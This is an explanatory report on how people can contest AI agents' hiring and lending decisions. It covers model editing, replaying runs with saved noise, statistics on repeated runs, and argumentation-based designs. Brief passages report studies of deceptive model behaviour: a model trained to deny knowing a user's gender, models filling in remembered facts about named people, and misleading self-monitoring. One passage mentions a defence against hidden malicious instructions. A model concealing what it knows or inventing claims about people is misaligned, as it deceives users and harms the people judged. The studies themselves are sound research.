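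Early tests also overstated how well editing works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that methods with reported success rates of about 96 percent succeeded only 38.5 percent of the time under realistic conditions. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded, so a wrong token could not affect the ones after it. Without this help, models often failed to give the new answer, or gave it and then contradicted it.

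Newer methods handle many edits much better. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts each change to directions that leave a chosen set of existing facts unaffected, which in the formula above means making r zero for their keys. UltraEdit (2025) made up to a million edits while keeping most of the model's other abilities. These results make large-scale correction more plausible, but a person contesting a decision needs her one correction to hold for every question that might affect the outcome, and she can't infer that from a high average success rate.

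### Facts inferred during a conversation

A model can also make guesses about someone who wasn't in its training data. Staufer cites a 2023 study in which large models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85 percent accuracy. These guesses are held in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a conversation, not in its weights. They disappear afterwards unless the assistant saves them as notes.

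In 2024, researchers at Harvard built TalkTuner, a dashboard that showed some of a chatbot's inferences about its user beside the chat. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open Llama model. Users could change these inferences and see how the replies changed. This is close to what contesting an input requires, because the user can see a false fact, correct it and get a new answer. But probes detect only the attributes their designers chose, and a loan applicant may care about something else, such as whether the model represents her as a gambler.

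Asking the model for its guesses covers more attributes but is less reliable. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had models write personalised answers from three facts about a user, then classify their own claims as stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes or fabrications. It argues that such self-monitoring is misleading. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to answer as if the user were a woman but deny knowing her gender. They could often still extract the hidden fact, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

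General tools for reading a model's activations are improving. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained models could recover biographical facts that the other model had learned in later training, even when those facts were not in the text it was reading. But these tools can give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so they are better for finding suspicious facts than for proving that the model used them.

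Deleting the messages that state a fact may not remove the fact. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which the remaining messages still referred to it indirectly. If a user deletes "I lost my job" but leaves a question about unemployment benefits, the model may still infer the job loss.

### What regulators have said

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him.

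A month later, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, wrote that companies can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. It added that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, this time in Norway. ChatGPT had claimed that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison, and had mixed the invented crime with details that resembled his real life. noyb said that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it could search the web, but that the false data might remain in the model. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint, so it was still open about 19 months after noyb filed it.

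Data protection authorities disagree about whether a model's weights are personal data. Nolte and colleagues report that the Hamburg and Danish authorities think they are not, because training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations. But the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that the answer depends on how easily someone could extract the data. Nolte and colleagues go further and argue that rights to correction and erasure apply to the weights. They compare a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which can contain personal data even though nobody can read it directly.

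The comparison is persuasive for facts that a model reliably reproduces, but less so for a statement it invents once. Either way, Silva may not need to settle the question, because once the hiring agent writes "has a fraud conviction" beside her name, the company holds a false statement about her in its own records, which she can dispute.

### Keeping remembered facts out of a decision

A person can't dispute a remembered fact that affects her rating but never appears in writing. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows that such facts can affect a model's output. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave some of those people the names of 995 public figures, and asked three commercial models to label each person using only the text.

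When the text gave an occupation, age or country that differed from the famous person's, no model chose the remembered fact. But when a sentence about Sheryl Crow mentioned only her walks and her vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her an entertainer. When the text gave no occupation, the model filled in a remembered one for 17 percent of the famous names and never for invented ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not tell.

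Almost all of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have caught the problem. The rate of unsupported occupation labels rose to 26 percent when the instructions included a threat to remove inaccurate annotators, and to 29 percent when they included a bonus for giving a definite answer. A company that pushes its agent never to leave a field blank may have the same effect.

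Wang and Song also asked the models to rate applicants' leadership on a ten-point scale from notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08, although Gemini had never filled in a remembered occupation. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.22, but that result was less certain in the data the researchers held back for confirmation. The effects are small, but Gemini's result shows that a company can't rule out the influence of memory by checking the facts an agent writes down.

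Replacing the name with "[PERSON]" stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in remembered facts, and so did a sentence warning that the person might share a name with someone famous. Masking is the better safeguard for ratings because the model then receives identical input for two applicants with identical files. Masking also makes it possible to check each case by running it with and without the name and using the masked result when the two differ. This check raised GPT-5.6 Luna's share of correct labels from 96.5 to 99.9 percent but required a second run.

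Even without a name, a CV that lists an unusual career may identify someone as clearly as her name would, and removing every such detail would leave the employer little to assess. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders, to try to stop models from learning facts about them. The resulting models could recall almost no facts about named things but were better at using documents. With passages from a Wikipedia search, one such model answered 44.9 percent of a set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7 percent for an ordinary model of the same size. It also declined to answer more often when the evidence was poor. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for one capable enough to run a hiring process.

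Until a model's memory of a person is as easy to inspect as a file, a company should require every fact about an applicant to come from a document or record that it can show her. The agent can still use general knowledge, such as what an accounting qualification involves, but it should treat any claim about Silva without such a source as unknown. This rule would exclude true facts in her favour, such as a prize the model learned about in training, but she can list the prize on her application, where the company can check it.

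## How is an agent's decision run again with one fact changed?

To run an agent's decision again, a company goes back to the point in the log where the false information entered, corrects it and lets the agent continue from there. Engineers call this a replay. But an agent can reach a different decision even when nothing has changed, so one replay that ends in approval does not prove that the false information caused the original refusal. The company has to repeat the chance events of the original run, or run both versions many times and compare the results.

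For example, the hiring agent rejected Ana Silva because of a fraud conviction that belonged to another person with the same name. Her replay should start where the agent opened the court record, so that the agent also rewrites every note based on it. The company should mark the record as someone else's instead of deleting it, because she wants to know what the agent would have decided with the correct fact rather than with no record.

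### Why an unchanged run can end differently

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a customer service agent handling a refund dispute. In their invented numbers, the agent has a 64 percent chance of looking up the order, a 20 percent chance of passing the case to a human, a 14 percent chance of asking a question and a 2 percent chance of denying the request. Two customers with identical complaints can therefore get different treatment. The chosen token also becomes part of the text the model reads next, so one different token can lead to a different search, different documents and a different decision.

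A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the output. In the refund example, halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87 percent, and doubling it lowers the probability to 45 percent. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

In practice, a model given the same prompt at temperature zero often gives different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

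The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up the numbers for each request. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks higher. A loan applicant's result could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

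The engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, which seems a reasonable delay for decisions that people may contest. But *DiFR* (2025) points out that exact repetition also requires the same model, software and type of chip. It adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other users' requests can affect which parts process a token. Storing numbers with more digits also helps, but according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), it cannot guarantee identical results.

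The outside world also changes between runs. A web page that the agent read in March may have different text in June, and a database that responded the first time may be too slow the second time. The model's provider may also have replaced the model.

### What a company has to save

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole run, because the final answer rarely shows where two runs parted. With the requirements for exact repetition added, the list is long:

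| What can differ between runs | What the company has to save |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Temperature and other sampling settings, and the state of the random number generator |
| The model's calculations | Model version, software and type of chip |
| The text the model reads | The full context of every call, including instructions, retrieved passages and notes |
| The software around the model | The rules for interpreting outputs, checking them and retrying after errors |
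| The outside world | Every tool result and the time it arrived |

A company that rents its model from a provider can save the text and the tool results, but it usually doesn't control the model or the chips it runs on. Some providers let customers set a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these providers may promise only to make results as repeatable as possible. If the provider withdraws the model, the company can't rerun the decision on it, however complete the log is. A rerun on the replacement would mix the effect of the correction with the effect of the new model. Even if the old model is still available, the applicant has to trust that the company used it.

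The company should first replay the run with the false fact still in place. If the replay is meant to reproduce the original run exactly but the agent does something else, the log is incomplete or the setup has changed, and a corrected replay would not be reliable either.

### What would have happened in the same run?

A refused applicant may want to know what the agent would have decided that day if the false fact alone had been different. She cannot learn this from an ordinary rerun, because it makes new random choices. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, call such a rerun an intervention. They reserve "counterfactual" for changing something about a past run while keeping that run's randomness.

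To calculate one, researchers describe the agent with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations in which each result depends on its causes and on a noise term that stands for chance:

choice = f(probabilities, noise)

Once the noise is known, the choice is no longer random, so the company can keep the same noise, change the fact and recalculate everything that depends on that fact.

It still has to choose the function f. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use Gumbel-max sampling. For each option, the software draws a random number from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the option's probability and takes the option with the highest total:

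choice = the option with the largest value of (log probability + noise)

This method picks each option with exactly its assigned probability, so a company can adopt it without changing anyone's chance of approval.

Suppose a lender's agent decides with a single token. The noise was 0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for approving. With the false fact, the model gave refusal a probability of 0.7 and approval 0.3. With the correct fact, it gives refusal 0.4 and approval 0.6.

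| Version | Total for refusing | Total for approving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | log 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.16 | log 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.70 | Refuse |
| Correct fact | log 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.72 | log 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.01 | Approve |

With the same noise, the correction turns the refusal into an approval. For another applicant with an identical file, the noise might have been 1.0 for refusing and 0.1 for approving. With the fact corrected, her totals would be 0.08 for refusing and −0.41 for approving, so the agent would still have refused her.

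Out of 100 applicants with this file, the agent would refuse about 70 on the false fact and 40 on the correct one. The 30 it approved on the false fact would stay approved, so a same-noise replay with the correct fact would approve 30 of the 70 it refused, or 43 percent. A fresh run on the correct fact would approve any of those 70 with a probability of 60 percent. The same-noise replay is therefore stricter for a refused applicant, because it reuses the unfavorable noise that contributed to her refusal.

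The 30 keep their approvals because of a property called counterfactual stability. Gumbel-max sampling switches to another option only if the changed facts raise that option's probability by a larger factor than they raise the original choice's. So a correction that makes approval relatively more likely can never reverse an approval. Chatzi and colleagues warn that this guarantee can fail if the software discards unlikely tokens before choosing, as many systems do.

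Reusing the seed is not enough to reproduce the noise in a longer text. If the corrected text has three more tokens than the original, each later choice may use a random number that was first used at a different position. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes much less space than saving the noise for the whole vocabulary. In their example, a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and keep the noise, the answer continues with the colour of lavender. With new noise, it continues by thanking the user for the question.

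### Two samplers, two answers

The result of a same-noise replay depends on how the software makes random choices, even if the probabilities are identical. A common method is to draw one number between 0 and 1 and give each option a part of that range as wide as its probability. Suppose the lender's software draws 0.65, and the probability of refusal is 0.7 with the false fact and 0.4 with the correct one. If the software lists refusal first, refusal covers 0 to 0.7 before the correction and 0 to 0.4 after it, so the applicant is now approved. If it lists approval first, refusal covers 0.3 to 1 before and 0.6 to 1 after, so the applicant is still refused.

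Both versions of the software refuse 70 percent of such applicants on the false fact and 40 percent on the correct one. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that experiments measuring how often each outcome occurs cannot show which counterfactual is right, because that depends on the sampling method. A lender that wants to offer same-noise replays should therefore choose its sampling method in advance and keep it. Otherwise it could look for a method under which the refusal stands.

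If nobody saved the noise, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues can still draw random values consistent with what the model wrote. In the lender's case, if we know only that the agent refused, there is a 43 percent chance that the correction would have led to approval. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study changes to a model's weights, including edits to single facts, and found that these changes often altered unrelated text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise for a student essay and replays it with a different target score to produce a better or worse version of the essay.

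### Replaying the world as well as the model

An agent that acts on the world gets back results with a randomness of their own, which no log of the model contains. In January 2026, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extended same-noise replay to such an agent. Theirs sets up a 5G mobile network. An operator describes the network she wants to test, the agent turns her request into settings, the network runs, and the agent writes a report on speeds and delays. She may then ask what the report would have been if her request had been different. The method has five steps:

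1. Change the request.
2. Replay the agent's choice of settings with its saved noise.
3. Estimate the random conditions in the network at the time. A neural network trained on simulated runs infers them from the original settings and measurements.
4. Run a simulator with the new settings under those conditions.
5. Have the agent write a new report on the simulated results, again with its saved noise.

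In the experiment, a detailed emulator replaced the real network, so the researchers could rerun it with the same seed to find the true answer. The replay method used a simpler simulator. In 100 test cases, the language model GPT-4 judged which of three reports was closest to the true one. It chose the replay in 92 cases, a plain rerun on the detailed emulator in 8, and a plain rerun on the simpler simulator in none. The replay's average error for network speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for the better plain rerun.

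The comparison somewhat favours the replay, because the researchers defined the true answer as the one with the same randomness, which a plain rerun isn't designed to reproduce. Still, it is encouraging that a replay on a simplified simulator could outperform a new run on the system that the simulator imitates.

The estimate in step 3 can be wrong, so Farzaneh and colleagues also repeat the method with several estimates and collect a set of possible reports. They use cases with known answers to calibrate which reports to keep and when to stop. This gives a guarantee:

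with probability at least 1 − δ, the set lacks an adequate report in at most a share ε of cases

For example, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, an operator could be 95 percent confident that the calibrated method fails in at most one case in ten. If no calibration meets the target, the method returns nothing.

This guarantee would help a refused applicant much less than a network operator. She learns nothing from a set that contains both "approve" and "refuse", although it always includes the right answer. The guarantee also holds on average across cases like those used for calibration, not for her case specifically. Calibration requires cases in which someone knows what would have happened, and an emulator can supply these but a hiring process can't. Farzaneh and colleagues study an agent that acts only once before it reports, and they leave agents that work through several rounds to future research.

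### How much does the correction change the odds?

A company can avoid the problem of saved noise by measuring how often the agent approves the applicant with each version of the fact. Suppose a lender runs its agent 50 times with the false fact and 50 times with the correct one, making new random choices each time. The agent approves the applicant 6 times with the false fact and 41 times with the correct one, so the approval rate rises from 0.12 to 0.82.

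Some of that difference of 0.70 may be luck. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true difference about 95 times in 100:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and n is the number of runs of each version.

| Approvals on the false fact | Approvals on the correct fact | Difference | 95% interval |
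|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 24 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.29 |

In the first case, the correction clearly matters. The lender could not have learned this by running only the corrected version. The agent sometimes approves the applicant on the false fact too, so a single approval after the correction might have happened without it.

The second case is inconclusive because the correction may have no effect or may raise her chances by more than a quarter. The lender can't honestly tell her that the error made no difference, and she can't show that it did. If the gap stayed at ten points, each version would need about 190 runs for the interval to exclude zero. The two sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, since otherwise either could stop when the results favored it.

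A lender may need fewer runs if it pairs them, using the same random noise for both versions of the file in each pair. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses this method to compare two different models, which generate text from the same noise. For a decision made in one token by Gumbel-max sampling, even a single switch from refusal to approval would show that the correction had improved the applicant's odds. Pairing probably helps much less when the model generates a long text, because the two versions soon produce different words.

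All these figures apply only to the conditions used in the replay. If the company reuses the original search results in all 50 runs, the runs will not show how different results might have changed the decision.

### A fact that looks irrelevant may still matter

A July 2026 study suggests that, for agents that search, reading a disputed document is an unreliable way to judge whether it could have affected the decision, although it would take much less work than rerunning the decision. For *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent answer questions that required several searches of Wikipedia. They then deleted one passage that the agent had read, kept everything before that point and replayed the rest of the search. Repeating this for each passage gave 23,322 observations.

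They scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches. They also measured how useful each passage looked by itself, by giving it to a model with the question and checking whether the answer improved. The correlation between a passage's apparent usefulness and its effect on the search was practically zero (−0.026).

One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first passage the agent found didn't state the party, but it named the governor, Linda Lingle, and the agent used her name in its next search, which found the party. A later passage that states her party looks useful but changes nothing if the agent already knows it. The study also found that names typical of the relevant passages appeared in the agent's next search 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names found only in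 irrelevant passages.

Something similar could happen to Silva. The agent might use a wrong former address to choose which local court records to search, and find her namesake there, even though the address seems irrelevant to a job in accounts.

The study is less convincing about how common this is. About 36 percent of the passages looked useless by themselves, yet the search went worse without them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that only 3 percent of passages helped the separate reader, so one would expect a figure near 36 percent even if the two measures were unrelated. On average, deleting a passage also made the final answer slightly better. This suggests that many of the measured effects were accidents of changing the text, which would also pull the correlation towards zero. Replays with a trivial edit, such as a changed comma, would show how large these accidental effects are.

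The wording of a correction can also affect the decision. An agent might respond differently to "no convictions" than to "the conviction belongs to another person", so a company should test more than one wording before it attributes the result to the corrected fact.

### When the corrected run goes somewhere new

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, showed how quickly an edited run can diverge from the original. Their agent carried out tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular car, by choosing from a list of actions on each page. They removed its chosen action from the list and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both the original and edited runs in only 28 percent of pairs. The word overlap between the two pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical words.

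Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs are no longer comparable after a single step. This is a serious obstacle for them because they want to compare what happens inside the model at matching moments. A person contesting a decision can still compare the outcomes, since two runs may visit different pages and both end with a job offer. The edit was also harsher than most corrections because it forced the agent to do something else. By the third step, the overlap between pages was back up to 0.67, so the runs did not keep drifting apart.

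Divergence between the original and corrected runs is a bigger problem for same-noise replay than for repeated runs with new noise. The noise at one position might have affected whether the agent originally chose "fraud" or "theft". In the corrected run, the agent may be writing a different sentence at that position, where the same noise affects whether it chooses "Monday" or "Tuesday". The replay still produces a definite answer, but it is hard to see why that answer is truer to the original run than one produced with new noise. Saved noise therefore seems best for short decisions, and repeated runs for long ones.

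In a corrected run, the agent may also request information that the log does not contain. Without the conviction, Silva's agent might have written to her former employer for a reference, but no reply exists. For some requests, the company can use an archive, such as a credit file as it stood on the day of the decision. It can also query the live source, but the response may include facts that arose later.

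A simulated reply is riskier because if a language model played the former employer, the decision would depend on a reference the model had invented. Even in the 5G experiment, where engineers understand the physics well, plain reruns had larger errors on the simplified simulator than on the detailed emulator, and nobody has a comparable simulator of Silva's former employer.

Replays also need to avoid real effects. Testing whether Silva's rejection was a mistake should not send Silva a second rejection email, and rerunning a loan decision should not add another credit check to the applicant's file. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents, reruns an agent's step several times from stored tool results. It records the action the agent proposes each time without carrying it out. A company could record proposed emails, payments and new records in the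 same way.

This works until the next step depends on how someone would have responded. If the corrected agent proposes to interview Silva, the company can't learn from a log or simulator how she would have done. It should stop the replay there and offer her the interview.

### Which result is the applicant owed?

Suppose a same-noise replay refuses an applicant again, but 41 of 50 fresh runs on the corrected file approve her. The lender could argue that the refusal is fair because it is the decision she would have received without the error. Using the replay also gives people no reason to dispute a misspelt street name in the hope that a fresh run will approve them.

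But it would hold her to an unlucky random draw that has nothing to do with her finances. The answer may even depend on whether the software lists refusal or approval first. Few people would accept that as a reason to refuse a loan to someone whose true record usually earns one.

A single fresh run is even worse, because it replaces one chance result with another. A lender that disliked the new result could also quietly run the agent again.

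When most runs on the corrected file agree, the lender should follow them, so this applicant should get her loan. Other applicants with the same true record had only one run each, and the agent will have refused about 18 percent of them. The lender might raise this as an objection, but it is a better reason to review those refusals than to uphold hers.

A majority means much less when the runs split almost evenly. If 29 of 50 runs approve her on the correct fact and 24 of 50 approved her on the false one, an approval by majority would depend on chance nearly as much as the original refusal did. Whichever decision is correct, at least 42 percent of the corrected runs got it wrong. A person should then decide using the corrected file. The New York court ordered a review because an error "may have affected" a parole decision. This applicant could probably meet that standard, since the runs cannot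 rule out a large effect.

The lender should publish its rule for judging the replays before anyone disputes a decision. The rule should state the number of runs, the share that must be approvals, and who decides close cases. If the lender sets the rule after seeing the replays, it can pick one that supports the refusal.

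## Can a decision be built so that correcting a fact updates it exactly?

A company can build such a decision by using a language model only to collect facts and arguments, and a fixed formula or set of rules to compute the verdict from them. A person can then remove a false item and see the new result at once, without the uncertainty of rerunning an agent. But the update is exact only for the items the model collected. The model may have misread or omitted a fact, and in some designs it also decides how much each fact counts.

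### Arguments that support and attack each other

Computational argumentation offers one way to compute a verdict. This field represents a debate as a network of arguments and calculates which side prevails. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1 and can support or attack other arguments. A rule determines each argument's final strength from its starting strength and the final strengths of its supporters and attackers.

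A common rule is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), published in 2016. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for the supporters:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the strengths of the arguments on that side. A side with no arguments counts as 0. If b is the starting strength of the argument under debate, a the combined attack and s the combined support, then:

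final strength = b − b(a − s) if the attack is stronger

final strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the support is stronger

If the two sides are equal, the strength stays at b.

Suppose a lender's system gives "approve" a starting score of 0.5 and refuses anyone whose final score is below 0.5. An applicant's steady income supports approval with a strength of 0.6, and an unpaid court judgment attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the lender refuses. If she proves that the judgment is someone else's and the lender removes it, the system can recompute the score without running the language model again. The new score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the lender approves.

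She could instead leave the judgment in place and attack it with the argument that it concerns someone else with the same name. An argument of strength c reduces the judgment's strength to 0.8 × (1 − c). At c = 1 the judgment's strength falls to 0, which has the same effect as deleting it but keeps the reason on file. She needs less proof than that to get the loan, because c = 0.25 is enough.

Removing one item doesn't help if the model has written the same fact down twice. Suppose it read the judgment and also noted "poor record of paying debts", at 0.7:

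| Arguments on the list | Combined attack | Combined support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, judgment, poor record | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.33, refuse |
| Income, poor record | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45, refuse |
| Income only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.80, approve |

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every argument should point to its source text. The lender could then remove everything that came from the false judgment in one step. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a similar system for classifying industrial data. The system drops a rejected argument from the calculation but keeps it on record, so an auditor can recompute the decision from the stored arguments without a language model.

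### Letting a language model write the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on judging whether statements are true. A language model writes one argument for a statement and one against it, then rates its confidence in each. These ratings become the arguments' starting strengths. DF-QuAD then computes the statement's strength, and the system classifies the statement as true if the result is above 0.5. A deeper version adds an argument for and against each of the first two.

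The statement itself also needs a starting strength. The researchers either set it to a neutral 0.5 or asked the model how confident it was. They used three sets of 500 statements, half of them true. These were the results for GPT-4o mini with the simpler version:

| Statements | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
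| Common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Questions needing several steps | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical questions | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |

A neutral start lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points compared with asking directly, so Freedman and colleagues' description of the accuracy as comparable to ordinary prompting is fair only for the last column. The larger GPT-4o scored 85 percent on the medical statements when asked directly, 74 percent from a neutral start and 83 percent from its own starting point.

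The more accurate version is worse for contesting an input. If the lender's model reads the whole file before it gives "approve" a starting strength, the false judgment can lower that number too. Suppose the judgment lowers it to 0.2, and the applicant's income supports approval at only 0.3. Removing the judgment gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the lender still refuses. From a neutral start of 0.5, the result would be 0.65. The lender could have the model set a new starting strength, but that would bring back the uncertainty of a rerun.

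Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument for a statement never lowers the statement's final strength, and strengthening or adding an argument against it never raises that strength. In one example, the system wrongly judged a statement false, and reducing the strength of a fallacious argument against it from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the verdict.

The proof guarantees the direction of any change, but a correction may have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the others are, so removing a different attacker changes nothing. Another rule, quadratic energy, avoids this problem. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web tool where people can try such corrections by moving a slider to change an argument's strength or by adding their own arguments.

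### Using retrieved documents as the arguments

An applicant's case should rest on documents rather than on arguments a model makes up. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved passages as the arguments. The language model only labels each passage as supporting the statement, contradicting it or irrelevant, and identifies which passages support or contradict each other. Every argument starts at 0.5, and the system computes the verdict using the quadratic energy rule. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system asks it directly instead, which leaves no arguments to contest.

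In the paper's example, the statement that coffee improves cognitive performance scores 0.67. A user who distrusts one supporting passage and trusts the contradicting one can change their starting strengths to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The statement's score then falls to 0.46, and the system rejects it. Users can also correct a passage's label, which would help an applicant whose evidence the model had misread as counting against her.

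With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, ArgRAG correctly judged 90 percent of a set of public health claims and 80 percent of a set of political ones. Ordinary retrieval, in which the model reads the passages and answers, scored 67 and 72 percent. But the model scored higher on both sets with no passages than with ordinary retrieval, so ordinary retrieval was a weak baseline here.

Both methods did worse in a test by a different group. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates and court cases, the model was right 74.4 percent of the time when asked directly and 65.7 percent with argumentative language models from a neutral start. On three sets of fact-checking questions, ArgRAG with ten passages was between 3.5 and 15.7 points less accurate than ordinary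 retrieval.

Han and colleagues also designed a version for debates that writes arguments from each speaker's point of view. It reached 78.4 percent accuracy, but a separate model that had read the whole debate set its starting strength. From a neutral start it scored 74.8 percent, about the same as asking directly, which suggests that a system can keep its starting strength neutral without losing accuracy, at least when real speakers supply the arguments. The formula doesn't seem to limit accuracy either, since a language model that decided from the same arguments and strengths was right only 75.1 percent of the time.

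### Corrections that carry over to later cases

In all these systems, a correction affects only one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) introduces ArgEval, in which a correction can also improve later decisions. The paper tests ArgEval on recommending treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

A language model reads four clinical guidelines in advance and writes a general network of arguments for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on how well the patient can function. For a new patient, the model only extracts facts from the case description. Software removes the arguments whose conditions the facts don't meet, and the DF-QuAD algorithm scores the remaining arguments.

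The researchers invented 360 patients and compared the scores for nine treatments with labels produced by rules that an oncologist helped write. Two models matched 86 and 88 percent of the labels when asked directly. ArgEval matched between 44 and 88 percent, depending on the model and settings.

The researchers then took a version with an 80 percent match rate and corrected its recommendations for one patient. They adjusted the strengths of arguments about one dose of radiotherapy. They also reworded the descriptions of two facts, because the model had failed to treat a tumour in the thalamus as ruling out surgery. The match rate across all patients rose to 88 percent. This is a large gain from correcting one case, but the researchers chose the case, and the invented patients differed in only five respects, so a repair for one was likely to help many others.

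Only the rewording corrected an input. The system had a wrong fact about the patient, and better instructions stopped it from making the same mistake with others. A lender could similarly fix an extraction step that keeps confusing people with the same name. But changing the strengths is a way to contest the rule, so the lender shouldn't weaken "unpaid judgment" for everyone because one applicant's judgment was false.

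### A record of facts and a fixed set of rules

The invented lender that scores applicants by their late payments doesn't need arguments. A language model could read an applicant's bank statements and count the late payments, and the formula would compute the score from that count. A late payment would then lower every applicant's score by the same amount.

Researchers have tested this design on tax law. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, describe a system in which a language model turns a written case into facts in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and rules that people wrote from the tax code compute the tax. They also reproduce earlier results from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), where the system could decline to answer if its program failed a check:

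| Model | Asked directly: right / wrong | With fixed rules: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% / 24% | 50% / 2% / 48% |
| o3 | 56% / 44% | 68% / 7% / 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% / 26% | 19% / 2% / 79% |

Fixed rules removed most of the wrong answers, but two of the three models also gave far fewer right ones. A lender could accept this if a person decided the unanswered cases, though with DeepSeek R1 that would be four cases in five. Kordjamshidi and colleagues, in their own tests, changed the amounts in the cases and the tax rules, and found that systems with fixed rules were more robust than models that answered directly. This favours fixed rules where people can contest inputs, because a correction often changes only a number.

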